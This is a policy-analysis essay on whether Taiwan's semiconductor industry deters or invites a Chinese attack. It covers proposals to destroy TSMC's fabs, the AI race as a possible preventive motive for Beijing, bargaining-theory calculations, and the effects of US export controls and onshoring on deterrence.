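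An automatic trigger would remove the temptation to wait, but it would add the risk of a false alarm. China massed more than 100 vessels without announcement in November 2026, and if such a fleet set off the trigger without an invasion, it would cause the damage Taiwan most fears. If officials had to confirm the invasion first, Beijing could again hope that they would hesitate.

Yadav and Reason think threatening demolition would also hurt morale, because Beijing could tell Taiwanese people that it had tried to save their industry while "separatists" blew it up. They add that the United States would have less reason to fight for the island once the fabs were gone. They find quiet sabotage, such as contaminating the optics of EUV machines or altering photomasks, more believable than demolition, and note that engineers might do this whatever the government decided. To evacuate key staff, Taiwan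 would have to hold out for a long time and guess correctly who was irreplaceable.

Another reply, *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* in The National Interest, objected that destroying TSMC would weaken Taiwan's own defense, since its missiles need advanced chips too. It recommended a chip embargo on China instead. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, rejected the idea of destroying TSMC in 2023 because she estimated it would cost everyone else $2 trillion in the first year. McKinney found this strange, since an invasion would do most of that damage anyway, and he inferred that Flournoy would be willing to buy chips from an occupied Taiwan.

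David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations (not the investor of the same name who advised Trump on AI) made the familiar objection that Beijing's wish to control Taiwan is older than the chip industry. McKinney replied that an old motive does not explain why China has held back for 75 years. He attributed that restraint to the losses China would expect from an attack, which now include chips. His reasoning is sound, but it does not show how much of the expected loss comes from chips. In 2024 he called the improvement in deterrence marginal and hard to measure.

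### "Blow up TSMC"

The article was later used as propaganda. China's Taiwan Affairs Office published a full-page refutation in December 2021, and sources linked to China then spread the claim that the United States planned to "blow up TSMC". McKinney says these accounts almost always left out that the plan applied only after a Chinese invasion and that Taiwan's own leaders would make the decision. Neal Robbins, writing for the SOAS China Institute in London, compared the effort to campaigns run by the PLA's propaganda units. The claim reached the top of Taiwan's government, and in May 2023 the defense minister said that Taiwan would not let the United States destroy the company.

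McKinney is describing attacks on his own idea, and Americans had made that idea easier to distort. The original article addressed its advice to the United States and Taiwan together. Sacks recounted that Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, later compared destroying the fabs to Britain's attack on the French fleet in 1940. Britain attacked those ships against France's wishes, so a Taiwanese listener could reasonably have taken the comparison as a threat from an ally.

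By 2024 McKinney preferred ASML's remote shut-off to explosives. Nobody would set it off by accident, it could disable all the EUV machines almost at once, and the threat is more believable because the Dutch would not be giving up their own industry. It would also leave Taiwan's factories repairable if the island survives, which answers much of the objection that Taipei would be reluctant to wreck them. But he warned that American export controls weaken any such threat.

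### Chen Wenling's call to seize TSMC

The best-known Chinese statement in favor of seizing Taiwan's chip factories comes from Chen Wenling, chief economist of the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a think tank under the state planning agency. On 30 May 2022 she told a forum at Renmin University in Beijing that if the West imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia, "we must recover Taiwan" and "we must seize TSMC". Bloomberg, in a report carried by the Taipei Times, noted that this was puzzling because the West had imposed those sanctions only after Russia invaded Ukraine.

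The longer translation in Chinascope's *China's Government Scholar* makes the condition clearer. Chen was listing ways for China to resist being cut off from supply chains, and most of the other proposals concerned trade with Russia and Europe. She also complained that TSMC was moving to the United States and said it was building six plants there, though it had announced only one. Her reasoning resembles Copeland's theory that states fight when they expect to lose access to something they need. In the translated passages, she did not say how China would run the factories without ASML.

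McKinney cites one other example, the columnist Chen Feng, who called Taiwan's chip industry a potential springboard for China's economy. He concedes that two examples prove little. Chen Wenling's job makes her more than a random commentator, but she was not announcing policy, and officials who speak for Beijing on Taiwan rarely mention chips. Her speech is good evidence that the idea circulates among people who advise the government, but a poor guide to whether Xi shares it.

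### Capture as a motive

| How China gains control | Machines and staff | Foreign supplies | Likely output of AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long invasion | Damaged; many engineers dead or gone | Cut off | None for years |
| Quick conquest with fabs intact | Mostly intact; EUV machines perhaps locked | Probably cut off | Mostly gone within months |
| Political surrender under a quarantine | Intact | May continue | Could continue for years |

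The entries are judgements, and the middle row is the least certain. After any invasion, the fabs are much more likely to be lost than to be used by China, so wanting to own TSMC is a poor reason for China to start a war. It is a better reason to choose a quarantine over an invasion, because Beijing would have an incentive to keep the fabs running under a quarantine. Roger Chifeng Liu argues that concentrating so much production on one island invites others to secure control of it early.

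The semiconductor analyst Claus Aasholm raised the possibility, reported by Tom's Hardware, that Beijing might accept or even prefer the destruction of the fabs. If so, neither a kill switch nor a "broken nest" strategy would deter an attack, because losing TSMC would give China something it already wanted, including a setback for American AI.

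## Does the AI race give Beijing a reason to act sooner?

If Chinese leaders came to see Taiwan's chip factories mainly as the source of American AI, they might accept losing them in a war. They would also have a reason to act sooner if they thought the United States was about to pull far ahead, or that American companies would soon be able to do without the factories. Scholars call this a preventive motive, meaning that a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later. In a pre-emptive attack, by contrast, the attacker believes it is about to be attacked.

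### Why a state that expects to decline may fight

War destroys things that both sides want, so it usually leaves them with less to share than a settlement would have. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why leaders who understand this still go to war. One is private information. Each government knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does and can gain by exaggerating them, so each may misjudge what the other would accept. The other is that states cannot commit themselves to a deal, because no court or police force stands above them to enforce it. A government may therefore turn down a deal it likes because it expects the other side to break it.

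Fearon illustrates the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on a truce. A declining state faces a similar problem. Its rival may offer generous terms today and mean them, but once the rival is stronger it can demand more, and nobody can hold it to the old terms. Fearon argues that preventive wars come from this lack of a guarantee, not from the shift in power alone.

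Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the shift has to be large and fast. A simplified version of the argument has two periods, with something worth 1 to divide in each. A war today gives the winner everything in both periods but destroys a tenth of it. The declining state would win with probability p₁ today and p₂ in the second period, so fighting now is worth 1.8p₁ to it. If it waits, the most its rival can offer today is the whole of the first period's prize, worth 1. In the second period the rival will concede only what the declining state could get by fighting then, which is 0.9p₂. The declining state therefore attacks now if

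1.8p₁ > 1 + 0.9p₂.

Suppose p₁ is 0.8, which makes the left side 1.44. If p₂ is 0.6, the right side is 1.54 and the two states can settle. If p₂ is 0.3, the right side is 1.27, and the declining state fights even if its rival offers everything it can today.

Powell found the same mechanism in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights before the 1967 war. Taiwan's chip output could be another case if AI matters as much for national power as its promoters expect. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's explanations to the period before one state develops superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and finds the commitment problem more worrying.

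### The shrinking window over Taiwan

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that this motive could apply to China. They say the United States has a narrow lead in AI that depends largely on chips made in Taiwan, while American export controls have cut China off from most of those chips. Stopping Taiwan's production would therefore hurt American AI more than Chinese AI, and a successful war could bring Beijing both unification and a more even AI race.

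That opportunity would not last, because an attack on Taiwan would do less damage to American AI companies as TSMC's factories in Arizona take over more of the work. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the United States is unlikely to gain meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. If China has an incentive to act, it is to act before then.

They point out that Beijing has already shown some willingness to attack American supply chains by restricting exports of rare earth metals and magnets in 2025. They also cite signs that the chip shortage is hurting China. The head of Huawei's cloud business said in 2024 that nobody would deny China faced "limited computing power", and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had to delay a model because it lacked computing resources.

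The PLA's modernization goal is for 2027, and the Communist Party will hold a congress late that year that may be Xi's last as leader. Taiwan and the United States both elect presidents in 2028. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also point to forecasts by American technology executives that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, will arrive within a few years. This timing could make a crisis harder to manage, but it is poor evidence that the AI race gives Beijing a reason to act sooner. Xi set the PLA's goal in 2020, before the current race began, and the elections would take place without it.

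In bargaining theory, a promise would remove Beijing's motive to act sooner only if Beijing believed that the United States would not use a decisive lead in AI to coerce China. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, observe that prominent Americans have said nearly the opposite. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has called for democracies to use AI to reach "robust military superiority" and has written of an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A concession made now is easier to trust than a promise about the future, which is one attraction of the analyst Ben Thompson's argument for selling chips to China.

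Powers-Riggs and Bresnick write that politics will remain the main influence on Beijing's decisions about Taiwan, and they do not predict a war over AI. They also list reasons for Xi not to risk a war soon, including a weak economy, corruption scandals in the PLA and its lack of combat experience.

### An illustrative calculation

Made-up numbers can show how strong the AI motive would have to be. Let L now stand for Beijing's loss if the United States gained a decisive lead in AI, q for the chance of that lead if China does not attack, and r for the lower chance if it does. The AI motive for war is worth

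(q − r) × L.

If L is 100, q is 0.10 and r is 0.06, the motive has a value of 4. If Beijing's losses from the war would be 30 on the same scale, AI alone is not a good reason for it to fight.

| What Beijing believes | L | q | r | AI motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 4 |
| An American lead is likely, and war would barely prevent it | 100 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 10 |
| An American lead is likely, and war would halve the chance | 100 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 30 |
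| An American lead is unlikely but would end Party rule | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 40 |

In the last two cases, the motive is strong enough to outweigh the losses from war. With L at 100, Beijing would have to believe that an attack would cut the chance of an American lead by at least 30 percentage points. It would therefore also have to think that lead at least 30 percent likely without an attack. Alternatively, Beijing would have to believe that losing the race would be a catastrophe, ten times worse than in the starting case.

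A small AI motive could still matter to a government already close to war. If Beijing's other reasons for fighting, chiefly the value it places on ruling Taiwan, came to 27, an AI motive of 4 would take the total past the threshold of 30, even though its reasons would still be mostly political.

Whether the motive favors acting sooner depends on how it changes over time. If production abroad grew so much by 2031 that an attack would lower the chance of an American lead only from 0.10 to 0.09, the motive would then be worth 1, and Beijing would give up 3 by waiting. But if five more years of modernization raised the PLA's chance of taking Taiwan by 5 percentage points, and Beijing valued the island at 100, the delay would be worth 5. Beijing could also learn by waiting whether advanced AI was as decisive as American executives say, although by the time it was sure, an attack might come too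 late to help.

The value of r is especially uncertain. A war would stop the supply of new chips but leave the United States with the chips it has already installed, far more than China has. Destroying TSMC's factories would therefore at first freeze the American advantage in compute.

### Do Chinese leaders expect an American breakthrough?

Beijing would have a strong preventive motive only if it believed that the United States might gain a lasting and decisive lead. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say that China's closed political system makes its leaders' views hard to judge, and that it is debatable whether Xi thinks AGI is near. They suggest that Beijing may be betting that talk of AGI is exaggerated, since it seems to put more effort into using AI in fields such as robotics. Besides large language models, Chinese researchers are trying other routes to advanced AI, including "brain-inspired"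 designs.

Official policy mostly fits that view. Beijing wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, and at the 2022 Party congress Xi told the PLA to speed up work on unmanned and intelligent weapons. But the government's "AI+" plan of July 2025 focuses on using AI in manufacturing and other industries, according to Domino Theory. In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still judged in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. A government can value AI highly as an industrial and military tool without expecting one breakthrough to decide the balance of power.

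China's policy on American chips is better evidence of how it sees the AI race than its speeches are. From July 2025, its regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20, one of the few AI chips the United States still let them have. In November, they banned American AI chips from state-funded data centers and stopped ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, from buying Nvidia chips. A government that expected the race to be over in two or three years would presumably have wanted every chip it could get.

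Domino Theory argues that Beijing was bargaining and that the tactic may have worked, because Washington later agreed to sell the stronger H200. Chinese commentators gave another reason, calling the American chips "sugar-coated bullets", a Mao-era phrase for tempting offers that weaken whoever accepts them. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, warned that the offer might be meant to make China lower its guard. Buying the chips also gave Washington a record of which Chinese companies wanted them and how many they wanted. All these explanations assume that Beijing thinks it has time to bargain or to build its own chips.

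However, beliefs can change faster than policy. In August 2025, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick wrote that faster progress in American laboratories could make Chinese leaders reconsider. By October 2026, Rendall and colleagues thought that AI's role in writing the code for new AI systems arguably marked the early stage of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster.

American rhetoric adds to the pressure on Beijing to act sooner. Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and David Sacks, who was his AI adviser, said that neither the United States nor China could risk letting the other gain a decisive advantage. Chinese officials can read these remarks as statements of US intentions.

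### A small gap in models, a large one in chips

Chinese models are close behind American ones. Sherry Hsiao wrote in a September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations article that most observers measure the American lead in months, although its true size is hard to judge. In July, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI rattled Washington and Wall Street by releasing its Kimi K3 model.

The gap in chips is far wider. Domino Theory puts China's output in 2025 at the equivalent of about 160,000 of Nvidia's best AI chips, against about 4 million from the United States, or 25 times as many. It doesn't expect Huawei to match the H200, which is not Nvidia's best chip, before late 2027. American spending is also much higher. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle planned to invest about $600 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, compared with a projected $70 billion or so for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and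 ByteDance.

Chinese companies have kept their models close to American ones partly by training them cheaply and partly, according to American rivals, by distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's answers. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in February 2026, and Anthropic made similar accusations against DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies 12 days later. As long as a follower can catch up this way, the United States will struggle to gain a lasting lead, and q stays low.

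An attack on Taiwan would also slow the companies that Chinese developers learn from. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), RAND researcher Karl Mueller considers the possibility that Beijing would be content to come second. China could let American companies reach AGI first, steal or copy the results, and expect to put them to better use. Preventive action might then look counterproductive, Mueller writes. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, expect the major powers to reach each AI milestone at nearly the same time. They think doubts about the duration of any lead would discourage drastic moves.

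The wide gap in chips could still become a wide gap in models. Even copied models need chips to serve millions of people. More importantly, if AI systems came to do most AI research, a country with many times more chips could run many more of them, and a lead of months might grow into one of years. Beijing's view of that possibility probably affects q more than the current ranking of models does.

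Katzke and Futerman reach a related conclusion by assuming that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that rivals would then have reason to attack a superintelligence project's data centers and chip factories before it succeeded, unless they did not understand its importance, did not know about it, or thought they could win the race themselves. Chinese companies' models are close enough to American ones that Beijing could believe it can win. On this reasoning, the narrow gap gives Taiwan some protection, and an American policy that widened the gap would reduce that protection.

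### China's move away from foreign foundries

Hsiao thinks the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance less for Beijing than for Washington. This is the most direct argument against a preventive motive. China regarded the island as essential to its "great rejuvenation" long before large language models attracted attention, so AI has added little to the island's importance to Beijing.

China also seems to be planning an AI industry that does not depend on Taiwan. Citing the Financial Times, Hsiao reports that Chinese regulators have considered barring companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using foreign foundries, including TSMC, to make their advanced chips. Hsiao reasons that if Beijing wanted to seize Taiwan's chipmaking capacity, it would not be trying to make Chinese companies independent of it.

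The proposal would go beyond American policy, which since 2020 has kept Huawei from legally ordering chips from TSMC. Alibaba and ByteDance would have more to lose than Huawei. Beijing would give up some of the world's best chip manufacturing to send orders to Chinese foundries, whose chips are slower and scarcer. This again looks like long-term planning.

Hsiao's argument is convincing against the idea that China would invade to *capture* TSMC, but weaker against the motive that Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe, denying the factories to the United States. The ban suggests that China does not covet the factories, but it also means China would lose less if they stopped, because it would no longer be buying their chips. In the earlier inequality for trade and war, the ban would shrink T, the value of the trade that a war would cut off, and so remove part of what restrains Beijing.

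Protecting Chinese chipmakers and guarding against new American controls are sufficient reasons for the proposal, even without any plan for war, and Beijing was pursuing self-sufficiency long before the AI race. The ban was still only a proposal when Hsiao wrote. If Beijing adopted it, the ban would be weak evidence of China's intentions, but it would gradually reduce what China would lose in a war.

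Hsiao advises Washington to use American dependence to make a business case for stability in the Taiwan Strait, both at home and in talks with Beijing. The argument should work better at home, because hearing how badly a war would damage American AI would persuade Beijing only if it does not want that damage.

### Does the race feed on itself?

Domino Theory describes the AI race and the military contest around Taiwan as a feedback loop. The United States restricts chip exports and moves production home to protect its lead. China sees this as containment and responds by building its own chips and putting more pressure on Taiwan. That pressure gives Washington another reason to move production off the island, which weakens the silicon shield and encourages more pressure. Each government thinks it is defending itself and sees the other's moves as offensive. In this account, the longer China's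 shortage of compute lasts, the stronger its incentive to exploit Taiwan's central place in the supply chain before the United States gets too far ahead.

Domino Theory argues that China would aim to use the world's dependence on the factories as leverage, by threatening or interrupting production. It does not expect China to try to capture them, because a "seized TSMC is a destroyed TSMC".

The most specific sign of such leverage came on 31 October 2025, the day after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. China's embassy in Washington posted on X that a Chinese satellite network, Jilin-1, was watching the Hsinchu Science Park, where TSMC has its headquarters, its research center and eight factories. The post was formally a warning to Taiwanese "separatist forces", but Domino Theory interprets it as also warning that Taiwan's chip industry would be at risk if export controls continued. The timing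 makes that plausible. However, the park is the island's best-known industrial site, and Beijing could have chosen it just to frighten Taiwanese people.

The record of military pressure fits the loop less well. Domino Theory notes that every large exercise encircles the same factories, but Taiwan is so small that an exercise around it could hardly avoid them. China held the exercises mostly in response to speeches, visits, an inauguration and an arms sale. If China's shortage of compute drove the pressure, Chinese military flights near the island should have increased as the shortage continued, but they fell in 2026. Beijing also eased off at times for diplomatic reasons, which would be harder for a government in a hurry.

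The evidence is better for the parts of the loop about chips. American controls strengthened China's drive to make its own chips, and fear of a war strengthened the American effort to move production home. There is much less evidence for the step from chips to military force, and the claim about timing depends on that step.

### The period before advanced AI arrives

AI could raise the risk of war even if it never gave anyone a decisive lead, because governments have to make decisions before they know whether it will. In the RAND and Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps writes that she thinks the long period of uncertainty before AGI is the most dangerous time. Governments cannot count a rival's AI capabilities as they can count missiles, so they may assume the worst. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises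 in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps concludes that faster and more open development could make war less likely by shortening the period of uncertainty.

Her remedy deals with Fearon's problem of private information, but it could make the commitment problem worse. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. Open testing helps only if it reveals a gap that China can accept. If it convinced Beijing that the United States was about to gain a decisive lead, the risk of a mistake would fall, but Beijing would have more reason to attack.

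Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, disagrees with Kreps about speed. He expected AI to do almost any valuable task on a computer better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, and thinks such rapid change leaves governments no time to build the habits and agreements that eventually steadied the Cold War. If a state believed its rival was close to neutralizing its nuclear weapons, the pressure to strike first "could become overwhelming". In terms of the calculation, Brundage is describing a government that sets L extremely high and thinks it has only weeks to lower q.

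Fearon, who wrote the 1995 article on war, argues in a paper for the same collection that such a government would be wrong, because even a very advanced AI could not free its owner from the fear of nuclear retaliation. To disarm China, the United States would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment, in an operation it could never test. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled in by sea. The United States could become much richer and better armed than China and still be unable to invade it safely, so Beijing's L should be well short of national survival.

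That reassurance applies more fully to China's own territory than to Taiwan. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize or defend territory that matters less to it than survival, and guesses that it would help defenders more, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance. Chinese troops would have to cross a strait about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest. If Beijing expected American AI to make the island much harder to take, it would have an ordinary preventive motive to attack while its chance of success was still good. This seems a more realistic fear than American world domination, since it requires only better targeting and drones, not superintelligence. China's own advances would offset some of the American advantage, and Fearon notes that AI-guided missiles could also help the PLA disable American forces early in a war.

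Other researchers also think leaders' beliefs matter most. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study, examines whether the race makes war more likely. The newsletter Import AI summarized the study's answer as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI", and described a dilemma for government advisers. Explaining how much advanced AI could change might help leaders prepare for it, but could also persuade them that a rival's progress is worth going to war over. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. He concedes that Washington has little control over the message, because AI companies make large claims to attract investors.

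Rendall and colleagues give further reasons for doubt. Policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence of it. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either starting a war over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. They add that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war.

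Taiwan also differs from other targets in the race. American data centers are numerous and spread across a large, nuclear-armed country, whereas the most advanced chip factories are concentrated on an island that the United States has no treaty to defend. Mueller recommends against creating such a "single point of failure", and Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that Washington should make the whole AI industry more resilient instead of concentrating on winning. A more resilient supply of chips would bring r closer to q and so reduce what China could gain from an attack.

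Mueller thinks that large wars between great powers will remain the easiest to deter, because everyone can see how damaging they would be. Small or deniable attacks are harder to deter. In the illustrative numbers, a cyberattack or sabotage that stopped TSMC's factories for some weeks might lower q only from 0.10 to 0.09, which is worth 1 to Beijing. If China expected to escape blame, it might lose less than that by attacking. An AI motive too weak to justify an invasion could therefore still justify sabotage, and a government that wanted to slow American AI would have good reason to try sabotage first.

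## Do export controls and factories abroad weaken deterrence?

Two American policies are changing who depends on Taiwan's chips, and critics say each one removes a reason to keep the peace. Export controls limit the Taiwan-made chips that China can buy, so China would have fewer of them to lose in a war. Onshoring, or moving chip production to the United States, should eventually let American companies rely less on the island.

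### The controls since 2022

Washington had already cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. In October 2022 it began restricting AI chips for China as a whole.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Nvidia needs a license to sell China its best AI chips, the A100 and H100; toolmakers need one for advanced chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | Stricter limits cover the A800 and H800, slower chips that Nvidia designed for China |
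| December 2024 | New limits on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration's "diffusion" rule limits AI chip sales to most of the world; the Trump administration drops it in May, before companies have to comply |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a license for the H20, a still weaker chip for China; Washington relents in July |
| January 2026 | Officials judge H200 sales case by case instead of normally refusing them |
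| November 2026 | Chinese companies need a license to use restricted chips in data centers abroad |

The January 2026 rule followed Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. The rule limits China to half as many chips as American customers buy and requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test them first.

Officials then approved licenses for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records list them as "Approved, not shipped". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Washington seems to have been more eager to sell than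 Beijing was to let its companies buy, although slow production or paperwork could also have delayed deliveries.

The November rule, by contrast, tightened controls on renting chips. Until then, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. The rule took effect on 19 November. Cloud companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a license or cut off their Chinese customers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarizes work by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

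### Thompson's case for keeping China dependent

Ben Thompson, an analyst who has lived in Taipei off and on for two decades, thinks US policy is backwards. In *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, published on Stratechery in February 2025, he argued that China has a strong incentive to leave Taiwan alone as long as it needs TSMC's chips. He said American restrictions had reduced that need while the American AI industry came to depend completely on the island. In 2020, when Trump barred Huawei from TSMC, he had warned that the cutoff would weaken deterrence.

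Thompson would let Chinese companies, including Huawei, order chips from TSMC and buy Nvidia's best products. He would also close the loopholes in the ban on chipmaking tools, so that Chinese foundries such as SMIC fell further behind. China would then have good chips but be unable to make them. The United States would subsidize factories for older kinds of chips and pay Nvidia to have Intel make some of its chips. Thompson admits he finds parts of this plan distasteful and even dangerous.

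Thompson's other reason for selling chips to China is to reduce its motive for a preventive strike. In January 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared selling the H200 to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson replied in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, depends on factories in Taiwan that Chinese missiles could destroy without an invasion. He wrote that if the United States alone were about to have AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to take TSMC "off of the board".

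Thompson's plan works only if Beijing cooperates. He expected Huawei to prefer TSMC's chips once it could get them, but Chinese regulators have told companies to avoid American chips and have considered barring those companies from using foreign foundries. The closest test of his proposal so far is the 879,000 approved chips, which had not shipped. If Beijing was the reason, it was refusing the dependence he wanted to create.

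China would also have to believe that the sales would continue. In the earlier inequality, a war costs China qT in lost chip trade, where T is the value of that trade and q is the chance that China would otherwise keep it. Washington blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, so a Chinese planner would be unwise to set q very high. Under Copeland's theory that expected trade restrains states, sales that Washington could stop at any time deter less than their value suggests.

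### The case against selling

One of the two main objections to selling chips to China is that its armed forces would benefit. The Commerce Department gave this as a reason for the 2022 controls, citing the use of advanced chips in weapons design and military planning. American officials have little means of checking how a Chinese company uses its chips. But China's armed forces probably need far fewer chips for targeting or planning than an AI company needs for training, and they could get those from smugglers or Huawei. Controls are better at limiting China's total compute than at keeping chips from its armed forces.

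The second objection is that sales would narrow the gap in AI. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. An H200 has the same raw processing speed as an H100 and more memory. If most of the 879,000 approved chips were H200s, delivering them would have raised China's total by more than 40 percent. That is a large gain for Chinese developers, but Broadcom shipped more than twice that much compute in Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Thompson accepts that his plan would "unleash China in terms of AI", but he thinks DeepSeek's success showed that the United States could not keep China out of AI. Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers, so he has a commercial interest in the controls as well as the security concern he describes.

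Both objections bear on deterrence as well as on the AI race. If better AI raised the PLA's chance of taking Taiwan by Δp, selling more chips would strengthen deterrence only if

q × ΔT > Δp × V,

where ΔT is the added trade that a war would cut off and V is the value Beijing places on Taiwan. If V is 100, a rise of 2 percentage points in the PLA's chance of success is worth 2 to Beijing. If q is 0.5, the added trade has to be worth more than 4 to make up for it.

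The location of the chips also affects deterrence. A chip in Shenzhen would keep working through a war over Taiwan, so China would lose only future deliveries, and a large stock bought in peacetime would make the first years of a shortage easier to bear. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, Washington could order the data center to cut it off on the first day of a war. For deterrence, renting chips to China is therefore better than selling them. American policy moved in the opposite direction in 2026, allowing more sales in January and restricting rentals in November.

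Washington had reasons unrelated to Taiwan for allowing H200 sales to China. The sales bring in revenue, and Chinese companies had already been able to use better chips by renting them. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may now train their models at home and run them in data centers abroad.

### China's chip output under the controls

China's chip industry has grown despite the controls, but they have kept it from making many advanced AI chips. SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend AI chips on a 7-nanometer process, and Huawei's output remains a tiny fraction of Nvidia's. Without EUV machines, SMIC uses older lithography tools and exposes the finest layers several times. In early 2025, Thompson expected that SMIC would not get much further until a Chinese company built its own EUV machine.

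Smuggling has added more chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At the world average of about 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in January 2026, that would be over 2 million H100-equivalents, above the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling through 2025. SemiAnalysis may cover a longer period or measure power differently. Both estimates suggest that China's AI companies depend more on Taiwan-made chips than official trade figures show.

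Figures for ordinary chips are harder to interpret. Global Taiwan Institute's *TSMC*, an early 2022 essay, says Chinese production met only 16 percent of domestic demand in 2021, while ISDP says China reached its 40 percent target in 2022. Output could hardly have risen that fast in a year, so the two figures probably measure different things. ISDP also reports that China's share of Taiwan's chip exports fell from 61.2 percent in 2020 to 53.8 percent in 2023, and that Chinese makers of older chips have started to beat Taiwanese companies in their home market. The fall in China's share could mean that China needs Taiwan less, but rising sales of AI chips to other countries would also lower that share.

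Much of this growth would have happened without the 2022 controls. By early 2022, national and local governments in China had already committed about $75 billion to chip funds, according to the Global Taiwan Institute. The limits on chips gave Chinese companies another reason to buy from Chinese chipmakers, which tends to make China less dependent on Taiwan. The limits on tools slowed those chipmakers down, which tends to keep China dependent. Thompson would therefore tighten the limits on tools and drop the limits on chips.

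He also sees a danger in China's investment in older chips. He argues that Intel is only a few years behind TSMC at the leading edge, but that nobody in the United States could quickly replace the cheap chips that TSMC makes for cars and appliances. If China could make these chips itself, it would lose less by destroying TSMC and could do more harm to everyone else.

### Chip access as a weapon against grey-zone pressure

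Taiwan could also use its chips to respond to Chinese pressure short of war. The Global Taiwan Institute essay, which calls TSMC a "silicon dagger", agrees that the threat of losing TSMC's chips would not deter an invasion, because the Communist Party could survive without a thriving technology sector. But China pressures Taiwan with fishing boats, dredgers and military flights because it loses little by doing so, and the essay proposes using the chips to make it lose more.

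In 2021 TSMC announced a $2.8 billion expansion of its Nanjing factory, which makes chips for cars. If Chinese pressure continued, Taipei could slow the expansion without admitting why, much as China uses unofficial bans and delays against other countries. It could also hold up chip exports. The threat would be stronger once Western customers could buy whatever TSMC stopped selling to China, which accounted for about 20 percent of its sales at the time. On this view, factories in America would help Taiwan, since TSMC could afford to lose more Chinese business.

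Secrecy weakens the threat, because a delay deters the next incursion only if Beijing knows it is a punishment. Once Beijing knows, it can retaliate, as it did against the United States with rare earths. Each delay would also give Chinese companies another reason to find suppliers at home. In September 2025 Taiwan openly restricted chip exports to South Africa, a much weaker country than China, for downgrading Taiwan's office there, but suspended the restrictions within days.

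The proposal is also less promising than it was in 2022, because American controls have already cut China off from most of TSMC's AI chips and left Taipei few to withhold. Most of the chips it could still withhold are older ones, which Chinese companies are learning to make. Still, this kind of threat is better suited to deterring grey-zone pressure than an invasion, since a modest loss might outweigh the modest gains from harassing the island.

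### What TSMC has promised

In 2020 TSMC chose Arizona for its first advanced American factory and planned to spend $12 billion there. In March 2025 it raised its pledge to $165 billion, for six factories, two advanced packaging plants and a research center.

In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan agreed that Washington would cap tariffs on most Taiwanese goods at 15 percent and that Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in America. Reuters' *TSMC's Arizona Plants Make Cutting-Edge Chips for Apple, Nvidia* (2026) reported that the $250 billion included $100 billion TSMC had already pledged. Taiwan's government would support another $250 billion of investment by smaller suppliers, mainly through credit guarantees. Companies that build in America can import some chips free of any new chip tariff, in proportion to the capacity they are building.

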